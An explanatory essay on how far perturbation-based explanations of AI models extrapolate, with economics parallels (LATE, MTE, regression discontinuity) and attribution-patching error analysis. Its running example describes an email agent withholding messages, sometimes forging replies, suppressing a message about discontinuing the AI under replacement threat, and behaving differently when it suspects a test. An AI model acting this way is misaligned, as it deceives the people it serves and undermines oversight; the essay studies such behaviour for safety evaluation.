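# How far explanations built from small perturbations predict the behaviour of AI agents

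## What a local explanation is, and the ways a situation can be far from it

A local explanation of an AI model accounts for its behaviour using small changes around one input, internal state or situation. Researchers delete a word, shift some of the numbers inside the model or alter one fact in its surroundings, and record how the output changes. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation. Much of what researchers know about why models behave as they do comes from perturbations, and people who deploy models would like to apply that knowledge to stronger pressures, new workplaces and failures nobody has seen yet. Using an effect from one range or setting to predict behaviour outside it is called extrapolation. Economists have long argued about a similar step, from a policy's effect on the people in a study to its effect on everyone else, and several of their distinctions also apply to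 AI models.

### Models, agents and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Software usually draws the response at random from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and statements about a model's behaviour are often about how frequently it does something. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. In practice, an agent is a language model inside a scaffold of prompts, tools and feedback loops. At each step the model writes some text, which may call a tool such as a web search or a file editor, and the result feeds into the next step. A run may take a handful of calls or thousands.

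The network turns an input into an output layer by layer, computing long lists of numbers along the way. An activation is the list, or vector, that one part of the network produces on a given input. A gradient is a set of slopes, one for each number in the input or in an activation. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly.

An intervention is a change that the researcher makes, rather than a difference the researcher observes. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people under a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Researchers can come much closer with a language model, because they can run the same network on the same input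 with and without the change.

In an invented example, an email agent reads a manager's incoming messages and passes on the ones the manager needs to see. One message recommends postponing a project, and the agent withholds it in 20 of 1,000 runs (2%). Researchers then add one sentence to the agent's instructions, "Your main goal is to finish the project on time", and the agent withholds the message in 50 of another 1,000 runs (5%).

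### How researchers build local explanations

The smallest possible perturbation is the one behind a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with networks that classify images. The score S that such a network gives to a class, say "dog", is a complicated function of the image I. Close to one particular image, though, a straight-line formula approximates it:

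S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the derivative of the score at that image. It has one entry for each pixel value, and the size of the entry shows how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in that value. One backward pass through the network gives all the entries, so the method takes very little computation. For the email agent, researchers would take the derivative of the score for withholding with respect to the vectors that represent the words of its prompt. The derivative describes only infinitely small changes, so it doesn't show how far from the starting point the straight line stays accurate.

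Other methods remove parts of the input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods share this principle and differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. These methods usually replace a feature's value instead of deleting it, because most networks cannot take an input with missing values. Some insert zeros or a neutral value, while others average over many values the feature could have had.

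LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is a widely used method of this type. It deletes random subsets of words from one text, records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula with only a few terms. Copies closer to the original count for more. Their weight falls with distance D as exp(−D²/σ²), and the researcher chooses σ, which determines how local the explanation is. The output is a feature attribution, a score for each input feature that indicates how much it contributed. If LIME treats the email agent's added sentence as one feature, a score of 0.03 would mean that, according to the fitted formula, the sentence's presence adds about three percentage points to the probability of withholding. The copies used to fit that formula range from nearly whole to nearly empty.

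Researchers can also perturb a network's internal activations. In activation patching, they replace one activation with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved value, and record the change in the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next word. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the result concerns only what differs between them. The pair of prompts fixes the range of changes, which is a single jump from one real input to another. For the email agent, the natural pair is the instructions with and without the added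 sentence. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the change in logits without replacing the activation.

In steering, researchers find a direction in the space of activations and add it while the model writes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, the direction is the average activation over one group of items minus the average over another, scaled to length one. At every position in the text, the experimenters add α times this vector to one layer, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. The run with α = 0 serves as the control. They measure how often some behaviour occurs at each value of α. Researchers choose the range of α, and the procedure doesn't stop them from using values larger than any text could produce.

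The last approach changes one fact in the agent's surroundings and leaves the network unchanged. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built environments in which a model can act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant selects workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 factors, including whether the instructions state a goal, whether the AI faces replacement, and the calendar date. They set each factor at random, independently of the others, and fitted a logistic regression, a formula in which every factor adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of the behaviour.

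Each effect is then an odds ratio, the factor by which a change multiplies the odds. The email agent's odds of withholding rise from 2:98 to 5:95, an odds ratio of about 2.6. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale to percentage points because rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a far greater relative change. Each odds ratio is based on the two to eight values that the experimenters wrote for the factor.

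### Describing a point and predicting elsewhere

Suppose a second company uses the same email agent, and the agent withholds 20% of comparable messages there before the sentence is added. The sentence will raise that rate to 23% if it adds three percentage points, to about 39% if it multiplies the odds by 2.6, and to 50% if it multiplies the rate itself by 2.5. All three rules reproduce the original result exactly, so the experiment does not establish which one is correct. Using a description of behaviour at one point to predict behaviour at another requires an additional assumption, and the choice of scale is one.

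Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to match the model's behaviour near one input, and warned that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". A feature that matters across the whole range of inputs may be irrelevant near this one, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda described a similar limit for patching, whose results hold for the chosen distribution of prompts and don't support claims about behaviour outside it.

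In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) called the two questions internal and external validity. An experiment is internally valid if the treatment made the difference in that particular instance. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises. For the email agent, the internal question is whether the sentence caused the rise from 20 cases to 50. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand such comparisons, but a silent update of the model between the two batches might explain it. Running the batches side by side would rule that out. The external question has no comparable remedy. Campbell and Stanley thought it "never completely answerable", and also noted that features which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other.

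The reason is that, as Shadish and colleagues argue, most causes have their effects only in combination with other conditions, and investigators seldom know all of these. In their example, a lit match starts a forest fire only if there are dry leaves, oxygen and no rain. The sentence about finishing on time likewise raises the rate of withholding in combination with a certain model, a certain inbox and the rest of the instructions, all of which the experiment held fixed.

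Economists face the same limit when they study people. In *The State of Applied Econometrics*, Athey and Imbens (2016) observe that even a careful study often gives little guarantee that its results hold for other populations or settings. Some of the field's standard estimates, such as the local average treatment effect, apply by construction only to the people whose treatment the study changed. Kirgis and colleagues apply the terms internal and external validity to agents, so that a benchmark score has internal validity if it reflects what the agent can do, and external validity if that ability carries over to deployment.

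### Six kinds of distance

"Elsewhere" can mean several things, and an explanation that survives one kind of distance may fail at another.

One way a situation can be far from the original is that the change is larger. Suppose the company fills its instructions with reminders of the deadline. If every sentence added three percentage points, as the original one did, five sentences would bring the rate of withholding to 17% and thirty-three would bring it to 101%, which is impossible, so the trend can't stay linear. An experiment with one sentence can't show where the trend changes, since the second sentence may add nothing and the fourth may cause a jump. Curvature, the rate at which a slope changes, is the first source of error in a straight-line prediction.

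Researchers may also leave the instructions as they are and change the email agent's activations directly. If they shift the activations ten times as far as the sentence itself does, the network may enter a state that no email or instruction would ever produce. The experiment is then the remote situation, not the deployment. If the agent withholds every message in that state, the result may reveal little about how it handles real email. Ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros, may also produce such a state. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that using values from another real prompt tends to keep the model closer to its usual states.

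A situation can also be far from a local explanation because its context is different, even when the perturbation is as small as before. For example, the same sentence could go to an agent in a hospital, where the message recommends postponing an operation, or to an agent that works in Portuguese with other tools.

Deployment also tends to change many things at once. Suppose the added sentence, a notice that another system will soon replace the agent, and the removal of human review each raise the email agent's rate by three points when tested separately. Adding the separate effects gives a predicted rate of 11% for all three together. The true rate could stay near 5% if they all work through the same mechanism, or reach 60% if each has most of its effect only when the others are present. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, which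 is 49 points in the second case.

Some changes matter because of what the agent infers from them. An agent's regime is the kind of situation it thinks it is in, which determines the rule of behaviour it follows. If a detail such as an implausible company name leads the email agent to treat the inbox as a test, it may pass on every message with or without the added sentence. Researchers would then measure no effect and learn nothing about real inboxes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this among the main reasons why good behaviour in evaluations may not predict behaviour in deployment. The number of words changed is a poor guide to this kind of distance, because a single date or name can change the regime while pages of extra text may not.

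The remaining kind of distance is rarity. The email agent might, once in 100,000 runs, withhold the message and also forge a reply to its sender. The chance that a given query produces a behaviour is called the elicitation probability. Here it is so low that a test of 2,000 runs would have about a 98% chance of missing the forgery, yet an agent that handled a million such messages a day would forge about ten replies daily. We cannot tell from the rise in plain withholding from 2% to 5% whether the added sentence makes forgery more likely, less likely or neither.

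### Why safety questions usually concern the distant cases

Some safety questions are local. An engineer who wants to know why the email agent withheld a certain message yesterday needs to explain only that case, and a gradient or a patching experiment may be enough. But developers can find and correct failures that are common under test conditions before release, so the failures that remain are disproportionately rare or dependent on circumstances that the tests left out.

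Severe failures are also hard to study directly. Researchers cannot give an agent real control over something valuable to see whether it abuses that control, so they build stand-ins, which differ from real situations in their own ways. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments and had to rework them until it appeared. They say it is unclear how well effects from such environments carry over to more natural settings. Their method still has an advantage over simply demonstrating that a model can misbehave. If a threat to the model changes its behaviour while other conditions vary at random, that is evidence about the threat, though only within the constructed setting.

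A further difficulty is that very different mechanisms can produce good behaviour on tests. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on a shortcut, and that the difference may show only when conditions shift. Local explanations are attractive because an intervention might reveal the shortcut in advance. But researchers also choose the inputs for the intervention, and they won't detect a mechanism that is inactive on all of them.

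The company with the email agent may be able to tolerate a three-point rise in how often the agent withholds a message about a schedule. It would be more serious if the agent hid a report of a dangerous fault, in an office where nobody had tested it, after learning that it would be replaced and with no person checking its work. That case involves a new context, several changes at once, possibly a new regime, and an act that may never have occurred in any trial.

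## Local average effects in economics and the people they leave out

A company can add a sentence to its email agent's instructions and be sure that the agent receives it. Economists seldom have that much control over a treatment. They can offer people a training course or a cheaper medicine, but people usually decide for themselves whether to accept. Those who accept tend to differ from those who refuse, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the treatment with the effects of those differences. The standard solution estimates the treatment's effect for only some of the people, and economists have argued since the 1990s about how useful such an estimate is.

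### Instruments and compliers

An instrument is something that moves people towards or away from a treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) illustrates the idea with the Vietnam War draft lottery, which Angrist had used to estimate how military service affects later earnings. The lottery assigned numbers at random to dates of birth, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve. If the number affects earnings only through service, any gap in average earnings between men with low and high numbers must come from the men whose service depended on the number.

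Economists call these men compliers. Always-takers serve whatever their number, and never-takers stay out whatever their number, for instance because of poor health. The lottery changes nothing for either group, so it cannot show what service does to them. The local average treatment effect (LATE) is the average effect among compliers, and Imbens and Angrist proved that a simple ratio gives it:

LATE = (change in the average outcome) ÷ (change in the share of people treated)

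The instrument produces both changes. The ratio works only if the instrument pushes everyone in the same direction, a condition known as monotonicity. Without it, people who enter because of the instrument could offset people who leave because of it, and the average outcome might not change even if the treatment helps everyone. In one of Imbens and Angrist's examples, two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. If the instrument is which official an applicant meets, monotonicity requires the more lenient official to admit every applicant whom the stricter one would admit, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria. Researchers cannot establish from the data whether the condition holds, so they have to argue for it case by case.

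*How to Examine External Validity Within an Experiment* (Kowalski, 2018) gives an invented example in which a health insurer mails a brochure about a wellness plan to a random half of its customers. The brochure raises enrolment from 25% to 60% and lowers average monthly costs from $459.50 to $442.00. Dividing the $17.50 reduction in costs by the 35-percentage-point rise in enrolment gives the LATE, a saving of $50 a month for each customer who enrols because of the brochure.

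The insurer is also considering moving everyone into the plan, including the 40% who ignored the brochure. The experiment has no data on what these people cost inside the plan. Outside it, they cost $490 a month on average, compared with $430 for compliers. It is not known whether the plan would save $50 on them, or anything at all.

### The effect at each level of reluctance

The division into compliers and others depends on the instrument, since a more persuasive brochure would turn some never-takers into compliers. In *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Heckman and Vytlacil (2005) start by ranking the whole population by reluctance to take the treatment, an ordering that does not change with the instrument. Each person has a position u between 0 (most willing) and 1 (most reluctant). If an incentive brings a share p of the population into treatment,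 the people treated are those with u no greater than p.

The marginal treatment effect (MTE) is the average effect among people at one position in the line:

MTE(u) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | U = u]

Y₁ is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y₀ is the outcome without it, and E is the average. If the MTE is the same at every u, every group of compliers has the same average response, so the choice of instrument does not matter. In practice, people often know something about how much they would gain, and those who expect to gain most take the treatment first.

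Researchers can estimate the MTE directly if the incentive varies continuously. Raising take-up very slightly above p brings in only people at position p, so any change in the population's average outcome comes from them. MTE(p) is therefore the slope of the average outcome against take-up at p. The method uses small changes, as neural network gradients do, and has a similar limit. It works only within the support, the range of take-up that the data cover. If no incentive in the study raised take-up above 78%, researchers cannot measure the slope beyond that point.

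### A worked example with mosquito nets

Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2017), in *Identification and Extrapolation with Instrumental Variables*, built an example in which the full answer is known. The treatment is buying a mosquito net, the outcome is catching malaria, and the instrument is a subsidy at one of four levels. The take-up rates come from an experiment in Kenya by Pascaline Dupas. They are 12%, 29%, 48% and 78%, from the smallest subsidy to the largest. The health effects are made up for the illustration:

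MTE(u) = −0.55 + 0.8u − 0.35u²

A net lowers the probability of malaria by 55 percentage points at u = 0 and by 10 points at u = 1. One reason could be that people who know there are many mosquitoes where they sleep are keener to buy a net.

A researcher running this experiment would see only the take-up and malaria rates at each subsidy, not the formulas behind them. In the example, those formulas imply that 38.96% of people catch malaria at the smallest subsidy and 32.13% at the next. The malaria rate falls by 6.83 points while take-up rises by 17 points, so the LATE is −6.83/17, or about −0.40.

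The same calculation gives about −0.29 for the rise in take-up from 29% to 48% and about −0.19 for the rise from 48% to 78%. The table also includes the people at either end of the line, whose behaviour no subsidy in the experiment changed.

| Position in the line (u) | Who they are | Share of population | Average effect of a net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.12 | Buy even at the smallest subsidy | 12% | −0.50 |
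| 0.12 to 0.29 | Buy once take-up reaches 29% | 17% | −0.40 |
| 0.29 to 0.48 | Buy once take-up reaches 48% | 19% | −0.29 |
| 0.48 to 0.78 | Buy only at the largest subsidy | 30% | −0.19 |
| 0.78 to 1 | Do not buy at any of the four subsidies | 22% | −0.12 |

The average effect over the whole population is −0.27. Each local average treatment effect (LATE) is correct for its own group, but none equals the effect on the 22% whom no subsidy reaches.

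A researcher who has only the two LATEs of −0.40 and −0.29 might naturally predict the effect on that 22% by placing each LATE at the midpoint of its range (0.205 and 0.385) and extending a straight line through them. At 0.89, the midpoint of the unreached group, the line gives an effect of almost zero. A government relying on it would conclude that nets do not protect these people, but a net would lower their risk by 12 percentage points. The line fails because the MTE flattens as reluctance rises.

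The same line is much more accurate over a short distance. For the most willing 12%, whose midpoint is 0.06, it predicts −0.49, and the true value is −0.50. For the group between 0.48 and 0.78, it predicts −0.15 instead of −0.19, so a researcher who also had data from the largest subsidy would see it becoming less accurate. If the researcher had all three LATEs and knew that the MTE was quadratic, they could recover the formula exactly, because three averages determine its three coefficients. But the three LATEs alone can't show that the MTE is quadratic, because many other curves fit them equally well.

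### Which average a policy needs

Most effects that economists report are weighted averages of the MTE, and they differ only in how much weight they give each position in the line. The population average weights everyone equally. A LATE gives equal weight to everyone between two take-up rates and none to anyone else. The average effect on the treated gives more weight to willing people, because they buy at more of the subsidy levels. In the net example, if a quarter of the population faces each subsidy, the average effect is −0.37 on the treated and −0.19 on the untreated.

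A standard instrumental-variables estimate that uses all four subsidies at once, coded 1 to 4, is also a weighted average of the three LATEs, with weights of 24%, 35% and 41%. It comes to −0.28, which is close to the population average of −0.27, but only by luck, because it gives no weight to the 34% of people at the two ends.

Heckman and Vytlacil recommend choosing the weights to fit the decision. Their policy-relevant treatment effect compares two policies and divides the difference in average outcomes by the difference in the share of people treated:

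PRTE = (E[Y under new policy] − E[Y under old policy]) ÷ (E[D under new policy] − E[D under old policy])

D is 1 if a person takes the treatment and 0 otherwise. A LATE is the special case in which the two policies are two values of the instrument already in the study. The definition also assumes that the new policy changes who takes the treatment without changing anyone's reluctance to take it or its effect on them. For example, a larger subsidy for nets must not lower malaria among people without nets by reducing the number of mosquitoes.

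Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil developed a marginal version of the policy-relevant effect for small reforms in 2010. It is the limit of that effect as the change in policy shrinks to zero. It concerns only people who are on the verge of taking the treatment now, so with a continuous instrument it may need no data from outside the current range. Mogstad and Torgovitsky point out that, for the same reason, it does not describe a significant departure from existing policy.

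In the net example, suppose everyone faces the smallest subsidy and 12% of people buy. A tiny increase in the subsidy would reach people at u = 0.12, for whom a net lowers the risk of malaria by 46 points. A programme that persuaded everybody to use a net would reach the other 88%, for whom the average reduction is 23 points. The marginal effect is therefore accurate for the next few buyers but about twice the average effect of the full programme.

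### The dispute over local effects

All sides in the dispute accept that a LATE is not the effect on everyone. They disagree about whether researchers should estimate it anyway, and what to do about the people it leaves out.

Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, objects that researchers choose an instrument first and let it determine what they measure, when they should first decide what to measure and then find a way to measure it. In his example, the World Bank wants to know whether building railway stations would reduce poverty in Chinese cities. Researchers choose as their instrument whether the government has designated a city as part of a special infrastructure zone. They then estimate the average effect among cities that built a station because of the designation. This is not the average effect across designated cities or across all cities,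 and Deaton sees no general reason why the Bank should want it.

Heckman and Vytlacil make the same point more formally. Two economists with the same data and different valid instruments will estimate different quantities, and both can be right. The net experiment gives −0.40 or −0.19 depending on which subsidies one compares. Mogstad and Torgovitsky describe a real case, how family size affects how well children do. Studies have used twin births, or the sexes of the earlier children, as instruments for having another child, and tend to find small effects. But parents who have an extra child only because of twins may differ from parents who would respond to a tax break. When Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall reanalysed one of these studies with a method that extrapolates to other families, they found the effect varied a great deal.

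Deaton also objects that the estimate explains too little, because it averages over a group nobody described in advance. He does not mind that the effect is local, which is true of many estimates. A railway station may reduce poverty in one city and do nothing in another, and the average hides the reasons for the difference, which development economists should be studying.

Heckman's alternative is to model the choice itself. *Comparing IV With Structural Models* (Heckman and Urzua, 2010) cites the economist Jacob Marschak's maxim that researchers should choose estimators for their ability to answer well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions. A model of choice matters most when people have more than two options. *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models* (Heckman and Urzúa, 2021) considers people who can drop out of high school, graduate, or take the GED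 equivalency exam. An incentive to graduate may draw some people away from dropping out and others away from the GED. A single local effect then mixes two comparisons, and a policy that attracted a different mix of people would have a different effect.

Imbens (2009) replied to earlier versions of these arguments in *Better LATE Than Nothing*. He grants that the LATE is often not what researchers set out to estimate, and calls instruments a "distinct second best" to randomised experiments. But compliers are sometimes the right group to study, for example when deciding how much to compensate men whom the draft forced into service. They are not the right group for questions about a future universal draft, which the lottery data cannot fully answer. Men in poor health did not serve whatever their lottery number, so no analysis of the lottery can show how service would have affected them.

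Any figure for those men requires a further assumption, for example that service affects everyone equally, or that the unobserved factors behind earnings and enlistment follow a normal distribution. Imbens thinks such assumptions are often much less credible than the ones behind the LATE. He would therefore report the LATE separately from estimates for the whole population, and give those estimates either with their extra assumptions stated or as a range of possible values.

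Imbens also appeals to the track record of models of choice. In 1986 Robert LaLonde checked whether the usual statistical models, including Heckman's own selection models, could use non-experimental data to reproduce the result of a randomised experiment on a job-training programme. They could not do so reliably. Heckman and Joseph Hotz answered in 1989 that many such comparisons had skipped the basic step of testing the models against data from before the programme. The models that passed this test came close to the experimental result. So the record is a reason to test models of choice before trusting them, rather than to stop using them.

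Imbens has the better case on how to report results. A straight line and a quadratic curve can both match the first two LATEs for mosquito nets, but they differ by 12 points for the people no subsidy reached, so readers need to know which numbers depend on the choice of curve. Deaton is right, though, that separate reporting doesn't help a government decide what to do about those people. Knowing why the effect shrinks, perhaps because the reluctant have fewer mosquitoes at home, would give researchers something to check among the 22% and a better reason to prefer one curve. The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Edward Vytlacil proved in 2002 that the assumptions behind the LATE are equivalent to those of the choice model behind the MTE, so anyone who accepts one set of assumptions within the range of the data has also accepted the other.

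### Moving an eligibility threshold

Some programmes admit everyone above a certain score. People just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold measures the programme's effect on people with that score. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It is even more local than the draft lottery, because it gives the effect at a single score.

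Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, showed that the same data also reveal how the effect changes near that point. Let X be a person's score, c the threshold, and T equal to 1 for people at or above it. Using only people close to the threshold, researchers fit

Y = α + β(X − c) + γ₀T + γ₁(X − c)T

The jump γ₀ is the effect at the threshold. The coefficient γ₁, which Dong and Lewbel call the treatment effect derivative, is the difference between the slopes on the two sides. If γ₁ is large, people with slightly different scores respond quite differently, which is a reason for caution in applying the estimate more widely. If γ₁ is zero, the effect is flat at the threshold but may still change further away.

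The main example is the Adams Scholarship in Massachusetts, which waives tuition at the state's public colleges for students with high enough test scores. Among 18,456 students within ten points of the threshold, qualifying raised the probability of choosing a four-year public college by 8.1 percentage points. Near the threshold, this effect fell by 1.9 percentage points for each extra grade point, probably because better students could get into private colleges good enough to outweigh the saving. Lowering the threshold by two grade points should then raise the effect at the threshold to about 12 percentage points.

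This prediction needs an assumption beyond the ones that give the derivative. The derivative compares students with different scores under one threshold, while the prediction concerns a different threshold. Write S(x, c) for the effect on students with score x when the threshold is c. Moving the threshold changes both arguments, so the effect at the threshold changes at the rate

∂S/∂x + ∂S/∂c

The first term is the treatment effect derivative. Local policy invariance is the assumption that the second is zero, meaning that a slight move in the threshold does not itself change how students with a given score respond. It could fail if a more common award lost its prestige, or if raising the pass mark below which children go to summer school sent more of them there and made the classes worse. Dong and Lewbel find it plausible for the Adams Scholarship, which covered only about 16% to 24% of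 the direct cost of a public college and so was unlikely to change what people thought of these colleges. Macroeconomists call a related worry about large policy changes the Lucas critique.

Even if the assumption holds, the derivative gives only the slope of the effect at the current threshold. If the threshold were raised by five points instead of lowered by two, extending that slope in a straight line would predict that free tuition makes students slightly less likely to choose a public college. The effect is much more likely to level off before then.

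### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Economists call it selection when people sort themselves into treatment. This problem largely disappears with AI models, because researchers can rerun the email agent on the same message with and without the added sentence, and the agent cannot decline to receive it. There are therefore no never-takers, and researchers do not need an instrument.

The effect can still differ between inputs. Suppose the researchers test the sentence on 100 messages and find that it raises the rate of withholding by three points on average. It might add three points for every message, or it might add 50 points for six messages that announce a delay and nothing for the other 94. In an inbox where 30% of messages announce delays, the average rise would be three points in the first case and 15 in the second. An average over test inputs can mislead in the same way as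 an average over compliers, but the problem is much easier to fix, because researchers can look at the effect on each message separately.

Selection is a problem again when the treatment is something the agent does. If researchers instruct the agent to check the manager's calendar before it sorts the messages, it may check in some runs and not in others. The instruction is then an instrument, and the usual ratio gives the effect of checking only for runs in which the instruction changed whether the agent checked. Researchers can often avoid this by putting the calendar entry straight into the prompt, although reading a supplied entry may affect the agent somewhat differently from looking it up. Selection is also a problem when the only evidence is a log of past use. Companies that mention deadlines in their instructions may have more urgent projects to begin with, and an analyst who cannot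 rerun the agent has the same difficulty as an economist in separating the effect of the mention from the effect of the urgency.

Local policy invariance has a counterpart too. A rerun changes only the agent's instructions. If the company gave the sentence to all its agents, staff might notice that messages about delays were going missing and start phoning the manager instead. The agents' inboxes would then be different, which reruns on stored messages would not show.

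The greatest difference between the two fields is in what researchers cannot observe. Economists could not observe outcomes with nets for the 22%, because no subsidy in the experiment persuaded them to buy one. AI researchers can apply almost any intervention to a model, including ones far stronger than those that occur in use, but only on inputs they have. If an office has never shared its email, for example, a confidential report there of a dangerous fault will be missing from the data however many times researchers rerun the agent.

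## How large an intervention a gradient can predict

Large AI models have too many activations for researchers to test a change to each one separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). Activation patching needs a new run of the model for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the change in each activation.

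A gradient can mispredict the effect of a large intervention because the response flattens as the intervention grows, as it did in the mosquito-net example. With a model, though, researchers can calculate how fast the slope is changing and make some of the patches to check the estimates.

### The error of a straight-line estimate

Let a be the activation that researchers replace, and a + δ its value on the other input. M is the score they read from the output, such as the logarithm of the probability of a certain next word. The true effect of the patch is

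Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient g at the starting point:

Δ̂ = g · δ

Taylor's theorem gives the error of this estimate:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. δᵀHδ is the curvature of M in the direction of the patch times the square of the patch's length. The remainder Φ contains everything else. If the curvature changes smoothly along the patch, the magnitude of Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is the fastest rate at which the curvature changes between a and a + δ.

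Doubling the length of a patch therefore doubles the estimate, quadruples the quadratic error and multiplies the limit on the remainder by eight. Unless the gradient is zero, the estimate is accurate for a small enough patch. How small depends on the curvature relative to the slope, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn that comparison into a reliability score. They want to know the size of the error relative to the estimate, |Δ − Δ̂| / |Δ̂|. Leaving out the remainder gives

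R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

If R is 0.1, the error should be about a tenth of the estimate. If R is 1, the quadratic term is as large as the estimate and would either cancel it or double it. Zhang and Wang divide by the estimate because dividing by the true effect would require making the patch. R differs from the actual relative error by at most |Φ| / |Δ̂|, so it is a good guide only when the remainder Φ is small compared with the quadratic term.

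Researchers can calculate R without the whole Hessian because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. The full calculation takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. It also gives the quadratic term, which researchers can add to the original estimate to leave only the remainder as error.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how large a patch can be before the gradient no longer predicts its effect. For a fixed direction, R is proportional to the patch's length, because the numerator grows with the square of the length and the denominator grows with the length. If a full patch has an R of 0.9, going a third of the way in the same direction gives an R of 0.3.

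### Overshoot and saturation in a simple curve

Suppose the activation is a single number a and the output is tanh(a), an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and levels off towards 1 as a increases. At a = 0.5 the output is 0.46, and the slope is 0.79 and falling (the second derivative is −0.73). A patch that adds 2 to a raises the output to 0.99, a change of 0.52. The gradient predicts a change of 1.57, three times the true change, which would put the output at about 2, even though tanh is always below 1.

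The quadratic term is ½ × (−0.73) × 2², or −1.45. Adding it reduces the prediction to 0.12, which is now too small. The table shows how accurate the two estimates are for patches of other sizes from the same starting point.

| Amount added to a | True change | Gradient estimate | Estimate with quadratic term | Reliability score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
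| 1 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 3.15 | −2.67 | 1.85 |

The corrected estimate is excellent when the patch adds up to about 1. When the patch adds 4, the corrected estimate is worse than the uncorrected one and has the wrong sign. The correction overshoots because the corrected formula is a parabola. It matches tanh closely at the starting point, but it peaks once the patch has added about 1.1 and then falls, while tanh keeps rising.

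One remedy is to take shorter steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each. For a first step from 0.5 to 1.5, the predicted increase is 0.42. The slope at 1.5 is only 0.18, and the second step adds 0.02, for a total of 0.44. With five steps, the total is 0.51. Zhang and Wang show that using K steps reduces the upper limit on the error by a factor of K².

Following the path also works without second derivatives. The average slope between 0.5 and 2.5 is 0.26, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives exactly the true change. Integrated Gradients, a method better known for scoring input features, estimates this average from the slopes at several points. Such methods are more accurate because they are less local. They run the model at states between the two endpoints, so they capture the flattening that the slope at 0.5 does not show.

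The same curve also shows how a gradient can miss an important effect. Subtracting 2 from 2.5, which reverses the earlier patch, changes the output by −0.52, but the slope at 2.5 is only 0.027, so the gradient predicts −0.05. The curve is saturated there, meaning that it has levelled off and small changes to the input barely affect the output. The quadratic term improves the estimate to −0.16, and two half-steps improve it to −0.40. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in which a feature raises the output by 0.993 but would look nearly irrelevant in an explanation based on the slope at the end of the rise, which is 0.034.

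The estimate for the same two states can thus be three times too large or ten times too small, depending on which state the researcher starts from. For the email agent, estimating the effect of adding the sentence about finishing on time may give a different answer from estimating the effect of removing it.

### Early results with attribution patching

Attribution patching was useful even where its estimates were poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to look for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task. They scored every connection between components and kept those with the highest scores. Averaged over three tasks, this was better than an existing method based on activation patching at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and it needed far fewer runs of the model.

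Yet when Syed and colleagues compared the scores with true patch effects in a small model, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27). They concluded that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the worst overestimates, they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found a curve that flattens, like tanh starting from 0.5. These results are compatible, because choosing which connections to keep requires only a roughly correct ranking, while predicting the effect of a large change also requires accurate sizes.

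Kramár and colleagues were more concerned about important components that attribution patching misses, and they found two reasons it misses them. One is saturation in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. These weights add to one, so if one token has nearly all the weight, a small change barely alters them. They therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

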